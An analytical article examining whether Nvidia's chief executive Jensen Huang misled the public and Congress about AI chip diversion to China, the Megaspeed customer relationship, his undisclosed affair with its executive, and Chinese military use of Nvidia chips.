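The best-known prosecutions came later, and Warren's case is easy to overstate if they are mixed in with what was public in May 2025. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026) set several of them against Huang's sentence:

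- **Malaysia and Thailand.** The Justice Department alleged that a group had sent millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs to China through the two countries. It announced the case in November 2025, six months after the interview.
- **H100 and H200 chips.** Prosecutors alleged exports and attempted exports worth $160 million. The department announced its crackdown on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* describes how Warren responded with a speech on the Senate floor, in which she worried that Trump might silence his own Justice Department.
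- **Servers.** Warren's release refers to $510 million in diverted servers. The Super Micro charges of March 2026 concern about $2.5 billion of servers in all, according to prosecutors.

Press reports also continued to add to the evidence. In a letter to Lutnick about the H200 decision, Moolenaar (2025) cited a 10 December 2025 report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was using banned Nvidia chips for a model.

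Huang could not have read any of this before he spoke in Taipei. The cases may still help Warren show that his statement was false, because indictments often describe shipments made months or years earlier. If prosecutors prove that servers were already going to China in early 2025, diversion was happening when he said there was no evidence of it. Showing that he knew would require evidence from inside Nvidia, such as a warning that reached him before 17 May 2025.

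Huang had told Bloomberg that customers policed themselves because they wanted to keep buying. Prosecutors now say that a co-founder of Super Micro, one of those customers, was smuggling. If they are right, self-interest was a much weaker safeguard than Huang had suggested.

### When Huang knew

Scott had promised in his opening statement to find out "who knew what and when they knew it". The most direct answer so far is in the 253-page transcript of Huang's House interview. The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize ‘gold mine’ in Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged in the interview that smugglers had taken AI processors into China, and confirmed that he was personally aware of evidence of diversion by early 2026.

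The phrase "by early 2026" gives only the latest date Huang could have learned of the evidence. Early 2026 is more than seven months after the Taipei interview, but the answer would also be true if he had learned of it in 2024. It would clear him only if he had said that he knew of nothing earlier, and the newspaper's summary doesn't include such a statement.

Huang is also unlikely to have first heard about smuggling on that date. The Justice Department had announced two sets of charges over Nvidia chips before the end of 2025. The National (2025) reported that after one indictment that year, the House China committee posted on X that America could not let its innovation "fuel Beijing’s military ambitions". Huang was on Capitol Hill on 3 December 2025 for a meeting with the Senate Banking Committee.

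The two parties in the House describe Huang's admission differently. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) says that in an exchange on pages 14 to 16, Huang refused to repeat his earlier denials and admitted there was evidence of smuggling only after repeated follow-ups. This account suggests that he gave up a position he could no longer defend.

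Gregory Meeks of New York, the Foreign Affairs Committee's senior Democrat, gave an account that is kinder to Huang, perhaps unintentionally. He said in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that Huang "now agrees" that some chips were diverted, but did not when he made his earlier denials. If Huang really didn't believe in 2025 that chips had been diverted, he was wrong but wasn't lying.

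Huang gave the Senate a different date, in answer to a narrower question. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, asked when he had learned that Megaspeed could have been diverting chips. "I would be guessing, but it would be around the 2025 timeframe," Huang said. Faisal notes that this is at odds with what Nvidia told news outlets at the time. It doesn't necessarily contradict the House testimony, because Huang could have heard that a customer might be diverting chips without seeing evidence of it. His answer also doesn't establish whether he heard this before the Taipei interview, because he was guessing and the interview took place four and a half months into 2025.

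NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) also reports Huang's testimony that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, that he learned of this only afterwards, and that he did not know the reason. If that is accurate, people at Nvidia had doubts about a very large customer before their chief executive did. That is possible at a company of Nvidia's size, although Huang has 60 direct reports.

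The best evidence that Huang had at least heard the allegations before Taipei is Nvidia's reply to Anthropic. In early May 2025, about two weeks before the Bloomberg interview, the company said that American firms should compete instead of telling "tall tales" about smugglers hiding "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in baby bumps or among live lobsters. Huang made the same argument when he joked about pockets and backpacks. It is hard to believe that he used his company's answer to the smuggling reports without knowing of any. He also told the House that he had seen such reports, although the committee's summary does not indicate when he saw them.

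Warren's third premise could mean that Huang had heard reports that Nvidia's chips were reaching China, which is very probably true, or that he believed them, which nothing public proves. His statement was a lie only if he believed them. Nvidia's reply to Anthropic suggests that the company thought the stories were silly, or wanted others to think so. In saying "there is no way that you didn't know," Warren treats hearing the reports as the same as believing them.

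Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman, offer a third possibility. When they released the transcript, they accused Huang of "willful blindness", meaning that he had avoided learning what he did not want to know. They point to the 138 times he said "I do not recall" and the 122 times he said "I don't know". One questioner asked whether he had a memory disorder. Their accusation was about his role in national security, not smuggling in particular, but willful blindness would explain how he could be sincere yet badly wrong about something newspapers had reported for months.

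These totals are less informative than they look, because the interview was very long and many of the questions dealt with matters that a chief executive might leave to others. Huang testified that export compliance and checks on customers were the job of Teter, the general counsel. But if Huang left the whole subject to his lawyer, he had little basis for saying publicly that there was no evidence of diversion.

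Better evidence would come from documents written before 17 May 2025, such as compliance reports, briefing notes for the interview, and messages between Huang and Teter. Some of these may be gone, since Huang testified that he routinely deletes his text messages. When members asked if that included messages with the president, he said he couldn't recall. Meeks said that Huang had promised to keep his messages with Trump and senior officials from then on. Deleting texts is common and doesn't prove a motive, but it leaves investigators more dependent on whatever Nvidia's own systems have kept.

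### How both sides could be partly right

Much of the disagreement turns on words that Huang and his critics use differently.

Lawyers and scientists use "evidence" for anything that makes a claim more likely, and in that sense there was evidence of chip diversion in May 2025. In ordinary speech, people often say "there's no evidence" when they mean that nobody has proved something to their satisfaction. Huang's explanation to Warren, that Nvidia's investigations had not convinced it about Megaspeed, fits this looser meaning. If he meant that, he was sincere and Warren is wrong to call him a liar, though she would still be right that he misinformed people. He could easily have said that Nvidia had looked into the reports and found nothing it could confirm. That would have told listeners that there were reports and invited questions about how hard Nvidia had looked.

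The distinction between chips and finished computers may help Nvidia on the question of compliance, but it doesn't justify Huang's remark in Taipei. He was talking about finished computers there, and he cited their weight as his reason for doubting that anyone had diverted them.

The distinction between Nvidia's direct customers and later buyers gives Huang a stronger defense. In Taipei he spoke of the countries and companies "that we sell to". If he meant only that Nvidia had no evidence against its direct customers, his claim could be true despite a busy black market further down the chain. He told the House that the supply chain has "too many points of leakages", and most of these are beyond Nvidia's direct control. But he said there was no evidence of *any* diversion, and an investor or a Commerce official who heard that would not have guessed that it covered only the first sale.

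On the most generous reading, Nvidia may not have confirmed any diversion by its own customers, and Huang turned that into the much broader, false claim that there was no evidence of diversion. Salespeople often overstate things this way without noticing. On the least generous reading, he knew that chips were being diverted and said the opposite because export controls hurt Nvidia's business. Both readings fit the public evidence. The first seems somewhat more likely, mainly because the claim was so easy to disprove, but a single memo showing that he knew about the diversion would change that.

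### "Any customer it believed"

Huang was much more careful with his words in December 2026. In his prepared House statement, he said he believed Nvidia had followed the export laws and had sold no restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting or would divert chips" (*Washington Sun*, quoted in Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Doesn’t Believe Chips Were Diverted*, 2026). He told the Senate much the same.

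The prepared statement is far harder to disprove than Huang's claim in Taipei, because it is about what Nvidia believed rather than about the facts. If a customer sent ten thousand chips to China, the statement would still be true as long as Nvidia didn't believe the customer would. The word "customer" limits it further, since most end users never buy anything from Nvidia. "Restricted chips" excludes whatever Nvidia could sell without a licence at the time. Huang also presented the whole statement as his own belief about what his company believed.

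CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) summarised the Senate version as saying that Nvidia didn't "knowingly" sell advanced chips to companies that diverted them. Huang's own wording goes a little further because it covers what Nvidia believed. For example, a sales manager might sell servers to a buyer despite being fairly sure, but having no proof, that the buyer is sending them to Shanghai. Nvidia might still argue that it did not know about the diversion, but it would be harder to argue that it did not believe it was happening.

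Neither version covers suspicion. A company can have serious doubts about a customer, decide not to look too closely, and keep selling without ever forming a belief. To test the statement, senators will need to ask what warning signs Nvidia had, who saw them and what that person did next. They could start with the "no sell" list, which shows that Nvidia eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed, as a company should once it believes the worst about a buyer. The date of that decision and the reason for it would show whether Nvidia kept shipping chips after it began to worry.

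It also matters whose belief counts as Nvidia's. Huang says that compliance was Teter's job and that he himself learned of the Megaspeed decision only after it was made. He could be telling the truth about his own belief about Nvidia's customers and still be wrong about the company's, if someone in Teter's department had reached a different conclusion and not told him.

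## Megaspeed: the chips Huang said he had counted and the relationship he did not disclose

Megaspeed is the best test of whether Nvidia's lawyers knew things that Huang did not. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in 2025, but a year later Huang was still vouching for it in public, in far more definite terms than he used under oath.

On 29 October 2026, the day *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials suspected Alice Huang of passing information to Beijing, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had checked that Megaspeed wasn't illegally sending Nvidia processors to China. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," he said, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story. He added, "And I think the US government also has as well."

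Teter's sworn account is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that he had counted the chips. Teter told the House on 2 December that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every GPU at Megaspeed, and that he could not rule out diversion on a small scale or at a later date. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports this from the transcript, which the two House chairmen released on 7 December.

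Huang may have meant that Nvidia added up the chips that went to Megaspeed according to its records, added up the chips that Megaspeed's sites appeared to hold, and checked whether the totals matched. He described something like that to the Senate when he said that Nvidia had compared its site visits with its shipments. But few people who heard "counted every one" would have pictured a comparison of totals. If Teter is right, the claim was too strong. Whether it was also a lie depends on what Huang's staff had told him. Somebody presumably gave him a report, and senators could ask who it was and what the report contained.

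Huang was right that US officials had looked into Megaspeed. Inquisitr reports that Nvidia knew the Commerce Department had checked on the company in late 2024 to verify where its shipments had gone. But the department asked Nvidia for sales records some months later, and Megaspeed was still under investigation when Huang cited the government in its favour.

### Three years as a customer

Nvidia took on Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. Teter testified that Nvidia's review "did not find any red flags", and neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure caused concern, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). Many cloud companies were new in 2023, which is an innocent explanation for the lack of revenue. Huang told Gallego that he met Alice Huang late that year at a dinner Nvidia gave in Southeast Asia for new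 cloud customers, and that almost all the executives there came from young companies.

In October 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere, so who owned a Singapore company could determine whether it was allowed to buy the chips. Gallego said to Jensen Huang that Alice Huang's holding company had directly owned Megaspeed. According to a transcript by Decoding Fox News, Jensen Huang replied that he had never heard of the holding company and remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) calls Megaspeed only "nominally" Singaporean and says it has deep ties to China.

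Megaspeed started with no revenue. Grunewald writes that it went on to buy at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, which it rented to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

According to a statement by the Justice and Commerce departments, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Shareholder Suit as Congress Schedules Huang Interview* (2026) notes that the statement does not name Nvidia or Huang as a target or establish that any chips reached China. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has since subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness.

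Teter disputes the last date. He says he ordered the block himself in October 2025, and that Nvidia never told the government it had happened in June. He suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". He recalled saying "Let's block them" after Nvidia's staff tried to inspect Megaspeed's facilities in Malaysia and did not see everything. By his account, Megaspeed had told the staff that the crates could not be opened because the Malaysian government was carrying out its own inspection.

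The date of the block matters for judging Nvidia. If Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June, it acted within weeks of the federal request and months before *The New York Times* disclosed the investigation. If it waited until October, the month of that disclosure, it left a customer under federal investigation free to buy for about five months. Huang told the House that Megaspeed was a small customer by the time of the block, so it may have been buying little by then. Nvidia's shipping records would show how much it sold to Megaspeed between June and October.

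Whichever date is correct, Nvidia had refused to sell to Megaspeed for at least a year when Huang gave his assurance in October 2026. According to Teter, it refused because Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff look inside the crates. Huang told Bloomberg about the count but, in the published story, mentioned neither the block nor the closed crates. Lawyers call a statement a half-truth if it is accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out. Even if Nvidia had by then accounted for every GPU, someone deciding how far to trust the count would have wanted to know that Megaspeed had once refused an inspection.

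### What a count can show

A physical count shows how many chips were in one place on the day of the count. That is useful evidence against large-scale smuggling, because a company that had sent half its servers to Shanghai would have trouble presenting them for a count in Malaysia.

Inspection is much worse at catching small thefts than large ones if the inspectors check only a sample, as they probably must at a site with thousands of machines. Nobody has published how Nvidia inspected Megaspeed, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a customer has 1,250 servers of eight GPUs each and has secretly emptied 25 of them. If inspectors open 50 servers at random, each has a 98% chance of being full, so the chance that all 50 are full is about 0.98^50, or 36%. In that case the inspectors would find nothing wrong, although 200 of the customer's 10,000 GPUs were missing. If the customer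 had emptied 250 servers, the chance of missing the theft would be well under one in ten thousand. Teter conceded that he couldn't rule out small-scale diversion, which is what one would expect from an honest lawyer whose company had checked only some of the machines.

The arithmetic also holds only if the inspectors choose which servers to open. If the customer chooses, or keeps some crates shut, inspectors can infer little about the rest from the sample. Unless inspectors record serial numbers, an operator with two data centres can show them the same machines twice.

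An inspection doesn't show where chips go afterward. Teter told the House that Nvidia's chips have no built-in tracking and compared them to Dell laptops and Toyota pickup trucks, some of which ended up with ISIS. The comparison is fair in that manufacturers do lose track of what they sell, but a company that doesn't know where its products are can't claim to have counted them. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has now developed software called Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify the identity and location of chips beyond its immediate customers, Mollman and Feldman report. He conceded that some customers or countries might not accept it.

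Counting chips doesn't show who is using them. A GPU that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba could stay in its rack in Malaysia and pass every inspection while a company in China used it all year. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Huang was responding to the suspicion that Megaspeed was shipping GPUs to China, and his answer did not cover rental. It was also unclear before November 2026 whether such rentals broke any rule. Still, the count would have reassured a listener worried about China using Nvidia's chips by any route more than it should have.

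As evidence that the count was false, Warren said Megaspeed's chips are "now reportedly popping up illegally" in a data centre project in Shanghai. Her opening statement didn't name the reports, and no agency or court has confirmed that the chips there came from Megaspeed. If they did, and they left Malaysia after Nvidia's last visit, the count was out of date and Huang should not have relied on it, but it may have been correct when Nvidia made it. It would be much worse for him if they left before the visit, because the count would then have been wrong from the start.

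Nvidia's two sworn witnesses, Huang and Teter, agree that the company never confirmed any diversion by Megaspeed. In his defence, Huang says Nvidia's site visits found nothing to substantiate the claims of smuggling. Teter, asked if he knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China, said, "I don't think I know that even today." The government hasn't publicly established any diversion either, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

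This is a real defence to the charge that Huang knew the chips were going to China, but a poor one for "counted every one", which claimed that Nvidia had checked. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence when an inspector has been refused access to part of the building. According to AsiaOne, Teter testified that nobody had raised a concern about diversion. That is surprising from Nvidia's top lawyer, because the company had received a federal request for its Megaspeed records.

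Teter also accepted a broader duty than the one in Huang's prepared statement, which covered only customers that Nvidia believed were diverting chips. He acknowledged that Nvidia should not ship to a computer maker if it knows the machines will go to a cloud company that diverts them. Much of what Megaspeed bought may have come through computer makers.

### The relationship he left out

In the Bloomberg interview, Jensen Huang also gave an assurance about Alice Huang. "Our relationship, our interactions, have been related to Megaspeed," he said, calling it "all completely normal and not unusual". He said his dealings with her were typical of those he had with Chinese customers and executives, and that she had left the company. Ten days later, Nvidia's board announced that he had acknowledged an affair.

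He has since testified that the relationship was both commercial and intimate, and that they had sex on a few occasions. He told the House that he regretted it, according to NPR.

The spying allegation has tended to overshadow the question of disclosure, which does not depend on it. Huang says it "never crossed my mind" that she was an agent, asset or spy, and he disputes that she is one. Inquisitr notes that CNBC reported that US intelligence had concluded she was an asset, while CBS News reported only a suspicion. China denies the allegation. Even if it is completely false, Huang would still have been sleeping with a top executive of a company that bought billions of dollars' worth of his products while his staff decided whether that company could be trusted.

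Whether Huang deceived anyone about the relationship depends on whom he was talking to and what they had asked. Silence alone can't be a false statement. A purchasing manager whose brother owns one of the firm's suppliers deceives nobody by not mentioning it to the colleague at the next desk. If the firm requires staff to report family ties to suppliers and he doesn't, he is concealing something the firm had a right to know, though he hasn't said anything untrue. If his boss asks how he knows the supplier and he answers "through work", he has used a partly true answer to create a false belief. Most people would say he had deceived his boss, and few would care that he had avoided an outright lie.

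The statement to Bloomberg looks most like that last case. Huang had no general obligation to tell reporters about his sex life and could have declined to discuss her, but he chose to describe the relationship as business. His answer to Van Hollen, that he had not shared the sexual part, treats the matter as an omission. That is hard to reconcile with his full sentence to Bloomberg, in which he said that their relationship and interactions "have been related to Megaspeed" and that "all" of it was normal. On its natural reading, that excludes an affair, though the published story doesn't give the question he was answering, which might support a narrower reading. His knowledge is less in doubt here than in any of his other disputed statements, since nobody had to brief him on the relationship.

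How much it mattered to investors is another question, which belongs with the law on omissions.

### What the board knew

Ricketts asked whether Huang had misled Nvidia's directors. Huang denied it. "I did not volunteer my affairs," he said, adding that the directors had only recently asked him about them directly.

That may be accurate, but it makes the board look careless. *The New York Times* had publicly connected him with Alice Huang in October 2025, so if no director asked about her until the autumn of 2026, the board let about a year pass.

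Ricketts wants the committee to subpoena the directors about what they knew of Huang's relationships and how he came to leave and return. Their testimony could settle whether Huang only failed to disclose the matter or also misled the board. If a director asked him about it in 2025 and he gave the answer he later gave Bloomberg, he would have misled the board in reply to a direct question, and his evidence to the Senate would be in doubt as well. If nobody asked, he still failed to report an obvious conflict of interest, which large companies generally expect their executives to do without prompting.

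Huang defended himself to the House by saying that nobody at Nvidia knew about the affair, so it "wouldn't have played a role" in whether staff told him that they had blocked Megaspeed. This is reasonable on the narrow point, because people can't be influenced by something they don't know. But the main objection to keeping the affair secret is that Nvidia's lawyers could have kept him away from every decision about Megaspeed if they had known. Instead, he remained free to attend meetings about the company and its executive, and nobody had reason to question his advice.

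In the spring or summer of 2025, a senior Nvidia executive named Raymond Teh told Teter about a meeting on a Singapore government investigation of Alice Huang, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of Teter's transcript. Jensen Huang, another Nvidia executive named Jay Puri, and a lawyer for Megaspeed attended the meeting. Teter testified that he first learned of Alice Huang from this conversation with Teh. He came to understand that senior executives wanted him to find out what was going on, and he began talking to Megaspeed and to the Commerce Department's BIS. Grunewald writes that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials who were investigating Megaspeed after Alice Huang's detention in Singapore, and that the Justice Department then took over the investigation.

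Teter, the Nvidia lawyer who asked Commerce about Megaspeed, apparently didn't know that Jensen Huang was personally involved with the customer's executive. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Mast, the Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman, said he believed Teter was "truthfully not aware" of the affair. Mast and Moolenaar have since asked whether Huang was using his company improperly to help Megaspeed and its former executive. The testimony reported so far doesn't answer that question. A company may properly ask a regulator what is happening to a customer, and Teter's call would look the same if Nvidia had merely been worried about one.

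Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its investigation of Huang's actions had identified "material weaknesses" in its internal control over financial reporting, and that it would delay its quarterly filings. A material weakness is a gap in a company's checks that could let a serious error into its accounts, whether or not one has occurred.

### What he told the government

Cortez Masto and Gallego asked about what Huang had told the government, to which he may have had a greater duty to disclose. People with national security clearances have to answer the government's questions on forms, and federal rules generally require them to report continuing intimate contact with foreign nationals. Whether Huang had to report a handful of meetings depends on the clearance he held and what the forms asked.

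Huang relied on his lawyers' view that he didn't have to disclose the affair. Gallego asked whether he had received this advice before or after the *Times* article about Alice Huang. "After the article," Huang said. The advice therefore can't explain why he had said nothing before the article appeared. It may still be correct, in which case he broke no rule by not reporting the relationship.

He also said he did not recall filling out the forms himself. This could help him if a form turns out to be wrong, because someone who doesn't read a form that an assistant has completed may not know it contains a falsehood. An error would still matter to the government, which relies on those forms to find out about such relationships.

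The House interview had already shown why the government might have wanted to know. Lawmakers asked Huang if Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his devices, and he said, "I do not believe so." When they pressed him on whether he had ever fallen asleep in a room with her and the devices, he said he believed he had, in Shanghai in 2024. That doesn't mean she touched them. But his first answer alone would have been more reassuring than the two together, and he gave the second only because the lawmakers asked.

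Gallego asked mainly about the suspicions. Huang's sworn answer that he first learned of them from the *Times* fits what he had told Bloomberg on 29 October, when he said the US government hadn't informed him of its suspicions. He told the House he had never received a counterintelligence debriefing about her. When Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked whether Trump had raised the allegations with him, he answered, "No, sir," according to *Jensen Huang Admits Nvidia Chips Were SMUGGLED to China* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article openly hostile to the Trump administration. He has been consistent on this point, and no one in the published evidence says they warned him.

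If the committee's summary of the 2025 meeting about Singapore is right, Huang knew more than a year before the *Times* story that a foreign government was investigating the woman he was involved with. But governments also investigate executives for such things as fraud and false customs declarations, so the news need not have suggested espionage. Gallego asked about spying, and Huang could truthfully answer no. A better question would have been whether he knew that any government was investigating her for any reason, and whom he had told about the affair when he learned of the investigation.

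### Where Huang and Teter disagree

On 2 December, after a nine-hour interview with Teter and before anyone else could check his testimony, Mast told reporters that it "absolutely" contradicted Huang's. Moolenaar said that there were "multiple discrepancies" about Nvidia's security policies, chip diversion, and the Chinese military's use of its chips, as quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers say Nvidia counsel contradicted Huang after closed-door House interview* (2026). These are the judgements of two chairmen who want tighter export controls, and neither committee has made a formal finding. Moolenaar also criticised Teter, saying that he "passed the buck to subordinates". Nvidia said that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's.

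The transcripts have since provided details of several of the disagreements. *Nvidia's chief lawyer 'didn't know what Jensen Huang was thinking', transcript reveals* (Combs, 2026) also reports that Teter disagreed with Huang's testimony several times.

| Subject | Huang | Teter | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Huang learned of the Megaspeed block | "Quite a bit later" | "Right away" | Inquisitr |
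| When the block began | June 2025, in his Senate testimony | October 2025 | Erfan; Inquisitr |
| Who controlled export compliance | Teter had "ultimate control" | A "team and companywide effort" | Inquisitr |
| Megaspeed's GPUs | "Counted every one" (to Bloomberg, not under oath) | Not all physically verified | *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*; Inquisitr |
| Alice Huang's request for a job at Nvidia | Did not mention it on 1 December, according to Meeks | Huang told him about it | Paoletto |

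The first disagreement, over when Huang learned of the block, is the most serious because both men were under oath and the subject was important. "I didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact," Huang said, adding that nobody had asked him. Teter said, "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it." If Teter is right, Huang knew in 2025 that his company had cut Megaspeed off, and he vouched for Megaspeed's chips a year later without mentioning it.

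Both accounts could be partly right if there were two decisions. Perhaps somebody at Nvidia stopped sales in June, as the government says, and Teter made the block formal in October and told Huang at once. That would fit both Teter's account that Huang learned right away and Huang's that he learned months later. Teter left some room for this when he said, "I'm only sure that we did it in October." But it wouldn't explain why Teter described recommending a decision that Huang accepted, while Huang described one that other people had made without him. Huang may also have forgotten the conversation, since it may have been short and he runs a very large company. That would be easier to believe if he hadn't known the customer's executive.

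Huang's answers also changed between the two chambers. On 1 December he told the House that he couldn't confirm when or why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Two days later, by Erfan's account, he told the Senate that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-ship list in June 2025 after Megaspeed refused to let staff inspect some of its boxes. He may have asked someone in between, which would have been proper. But the date he gave the Senate was the government's, which differed from the one his general counsel had given the House on 2 December.

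Huang's and Teter's accounts of compliance differ partly in emphasis. Mast said that Huang had named Teter as the person with whom "the buck stops". Teter resisted this but acknowledged that the compliance department reported to the legal team he ran, which supports much of Huang's account. Meeks came away with the impression that "no one" was really in charge, because Teter had talked of a group of about 52 people and it was unclear which of them reported directly to him. If Huang saw compliance as Teter's job and Teter saw it as everybody's, each may sincerely believe that someone else was watching Megaspeed.

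The public account of the job request is third-hand, since Meeks was relaying what Teter said he had heard from Jensen Huang. Meeks said Alice Huang asked for a government relations job at Nvidia while Jensen Huang was in China with Trump in May 2026. He thought, but wasn't certain, that Teter had advised against it. Meeks found it "incredible" that Jensen Huang hadn't mentioned the request the day before. That complaint has force only if someone had asked Jensen Huang a question that the request would have answered, such as whether she had ever sought anything from him or Nvidia, because otherwise he was only a witness who had not volunteered the information.

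His conversation with Teter is more revealing. If Meeks's version is accurate, Huang told his general counsel that a former executive of a blocked customer wanted to work for Nvidia, dealing with governments. If Mast is right about what Teter knew, Huang didn't mention that he had slept with the former executive. A lawyer advising on whether to hire her would want to know that, and Huang could have seen why without suspecting her of spying.

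## China's military and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

The first statement that Warren listed as a lie in the Senate was about China's military. Huang's actual words were largely a prediction, and it is harder to show that someone lied about the future than about a warehouse he says his staff inspected. Warren left out Huang's claim, which she had challenged in June, that Nvidia's share of the Chinese chip market had "dropped to zero". That figure described the company's own business, and investors had more reason to care about it than about most of what Huang said.

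### "We don't have to worry about that"

Huang made the remark about the military in an interview CNN broadcast on 13 July 2025. He was arguing that America would stay ahead if developers everywhere, including in China, built on American technology. Fareed Zakaria, the interviewer, asked what would happen if this also let China's military and intelligence services "turbocharge their weapons" with Nvidia's best chips. Huang replied, "We don't have to worry about that," according to the transcript of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025).

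Huang said the Chinese and American militaries would "not seek each other's technology out to be built on top of it", because the other side could cut off the supply at any time. He also said China already had plenty of supercomputers, so its military didn't need Nvidia's chips.

Warren said Huang had insisted "we didn't have to worry about China's military getting our chips". Huang was talking about what China's military would choose to depend on. Warren's paraphrase is close, but it makes his remark sound like a promise that the military would never get the chips.

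Huang had a commercial reason to be reassuring. In April the US government had banned sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. It reversed the ban the same month as the interview and had begun issuing licences by August, the South China Morning Post reported.

His first reason makes sense for some military uses. A navy that expects to keep a missile system for twenty years would be reckless to design it around a chip that the US government can withhold. But a laboratory can run a simulation or train a model on chips it already owns, which will keep working even if the US government later blocks sales.

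### What China's military was buying

The research firm Wirescreen examined 3,800 Chinese procurement records about high-end chips and computing. It found more than 500 cases in which military units sought Nvidia chips by name or technical specification, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. According to Tom's Hardware, the records run from 2019 to 2025 and the units came from nearly every branch of the military, including units that work on simulated nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks.

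In her opening statement, Warren mentioned the *Times* only when discussing smuggling, but this reporting supports her charge about the military better than the evidence she gave.

The records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but not that they delivered them. John Costello, who wrote the Wirescreen report, said that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. "Irrefutably" is too strong, though it would be strange if none of the suppliers had delivered. Huang had said that the military would not seek the technology, and the requests alone count against that claim.

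The Wire China found that since 2022 at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids to supply organisations that the United States had blacklisted over their military ties. The customers included five of the seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense", subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors and a unit of the People's Liberation Army. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips or their equivalent, but the records did not show Nvidia products in every deal. Nvidia names more than 120 partners in China, and a partner may sell many other companies' products.

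More evidence appeared shortly before the hearing:

- A Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200 chips in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).
- The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported on 18 November that China's military wanted advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons, and that Chinese processors still lagged behind American ones. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) summarises the findings.
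- Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* told CNN the next day that a research institution with military ties had used Nvidia chips. Its researchers had studied a possible invasion of Taiwan, according to The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nvidia Chips Used at Chinese Lab Studying Taiwan Invasion, NYT Journalist Says*, a commentator's account of the interview.

Huang could not have known in July 2025 about a purchase in October 2026. These later reports show that his forecast was wrong, but not that he disbelieved it when he made it.

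Some evidence supports Huang too. The contracts that The Wire China found were worth about $250,000 on average, while Chinese internet companies spend billions on computing. Beijing has also discouraged Nvidia imports since late 2025 in favour of Chinese chips, which is consistent with a fear of depending on an American supplier. If Huang meant that China wouldn't build its armed forces around Nvidia, he may still turn out to be right. But he told Americans not to worry, and a few hundred chips in a weapons laboratory may be enough to justify concern.

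### Nearly a million chips

Warren said that while Huang was giving this assurance, Nvidia sold "nearly a million advanced chips" to China, some of them to Chinese military companies. She did not cite a source or say which chips Nvidia sold or when. Whether such sales were lawful depends on the chip, the date and the buyer.

The figure resembles a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by TechNode (2024), that Nvidia would ship more than a million H20s to China that year for over $12 billion. Warren may have meant something else, but if she meant the H20s, ordinary Chinese companies could buy them without a US licence at the time. SemiAnalysis also put the H20's AI performance at less than 15% of the H100's, so a count of H20s overstates the computing power sold.

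The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia sold both the H800 and the H20 freely to Chinese firms. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, and Chinese firms could still buy the H20 when the institute was writing. The rules over the whole period were roughly as follows.

| Chip | US rules on sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100 and H100 | Licence needed since 2022 |
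| A800 and H800, made for China | No general licence requirement until October 2023 |
| H20, made for China | No general licence requirement until April 2025; licences available from August 2025 |
| H200 | Officials have judged licence applications case by case since January 2026 |

An organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List needs a licence even for chips that other Chinese buyers can get without one. In the summer of 2023, it could therefore be legal to sell an H800 to an online retailer but illegal to sell the same chip to a blacklisted weapons laboratory without a licence. In many of the military cases a Chinese reseller made the sale, and Nvidia may not have known about it.

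The Defense Department keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" that it says work with China's military. The list is separate from the Entity List and doesn't by itself forbid chip sales. Domino Theory reported that Tencent, one of the first four Chinese firms approved to buy H200s, was on the list. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, disputes the label.

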